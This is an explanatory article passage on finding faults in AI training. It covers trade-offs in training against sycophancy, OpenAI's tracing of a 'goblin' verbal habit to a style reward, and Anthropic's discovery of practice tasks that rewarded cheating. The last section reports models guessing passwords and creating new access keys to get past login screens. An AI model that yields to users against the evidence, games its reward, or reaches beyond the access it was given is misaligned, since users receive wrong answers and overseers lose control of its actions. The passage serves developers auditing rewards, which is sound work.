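The researchers then trained the models to keep right answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving in fell by 33 percentage points, but its rate of accepting correct evidence also fell, by 54 points. Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure well before the training, gave in more often afterward on all four sets of questions.

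Training on both kinds of example worked better. On the fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving in fell by 26 points, and it accepted evidence slightly more often. But in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the two abilities still didn't improve together. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same components inside the models drive both behaviours, which may explain why training on one disturbs the other.

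These are small open models answering short factual questions, so the size of the loss may not carry over to a commercial chatbot. But testing only how often a model wrongly gives in would still be a mistake there, because it can favor the less accurate model. Suppose that in 100 disputes the model is right in 60, and the user is right and has evidence in the other 40. Model A wrongly gives in in 10% of the first group and corrects itself in 15% of the second. Model B wrongly gives in in 20% of the first group and corrects itself in 80% of the second. A team that measured only wrongly giving in would release Model A, although it ends up right 60 times and Model B 80 times.

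The test set needs cases where the user merely insists and cases where the user adds a relevant fact. If the employee insists that she can deduct her home office, the chatbot should keep its answer. If she adds that she also works from that room as a freelancer, it should reconsider, because the rules for self-employed people may differ. The evidence in Ma and colleagues' experiment always pointed to the right answer, so a team should also include cases where users bring convincing evidence for a false claim.

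A less sycophantic model can also be too negative. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic than its predecessors, but also less warm than Mythos 5 and more of a "wet blanket", meaning too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The audit doesn't show that one change caused the other, but a team that tracks only sycophancy would miss the problems with tone.

### Where the goblins came from

When a fault reaches users, the team has to find out which part of training caused it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such search in unusual detail. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models were putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

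After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, which led staff to check for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word "goblin". They found that ChatGPT used it 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and staff looked at where they appeared. Users who had chosen the Nerdy personality, one of ChatGPT's optional styles, received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives

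(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

so a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely to mention a goblin, if each mention came from a different response. Part of the reason was simple. The instructions for the style told the model to be playful with language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. But those instructions couldn't explain why the habit kept growing from one model to the next.

Staff next used Codex to compare the model's responses during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with its responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, whereas a reward unaffected by the words would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked or how large the differences in score were.

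OpenAI designed this reward itself rather than deriving it from users' ratings or behaviour, so a company can't avoid faults of this kind just by keeping user feedback out of training. Users were involved only through their complaints, which started the investigation.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the model also mentioned goblins without them. Staff tracked both cases during training and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in each, though from a much lower starting point without the instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the rest. The company also uses some of the responses a model writes during reinforcement learning as example answers in later fine-tuning, which can spread the habit further. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons,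 trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy style in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the style. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning the creatures.

The comparison of rewards is strong evidence because it held the task constant. The fall in goblin mentions after OpenAI withdrew the style is weaker evidence, because removing the playful instructions would reduce them regardless of how the reward had affected the model. To measure how much the reward contributed, OpenAI would need an ablation, such as training the same model without that reward, and it reports none.

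Another team can follow the same steps if it has stored each reward's score for each response separately and recorded where every reused example came from. It can then take flattering and candid answers to the same message and check which reward gives the flattering answers higher scores. Flattery is harder to find than goblins because a word search can't detect it, and the classifier used instead will make mistakes.

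Looking for such faults before they reach users also helps. Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some of its practice tasks on simulated computers rewarded destructive actions. A few began at a login screen but gave the model no password, which encouraged it to guess common ones or create new access keys. In a separate test with other tasks, all the released Claude models that Anthropic tested tried to guess passwords in every run. Anthropic then examined all its computer-use tasks, found that about half rewarded cheating or left an opening for it, and removed those from future training until it could improve them. Staff had checked the tasks before using them, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the loopholes. Developers therefore need to recheck rewards with each stronger model.
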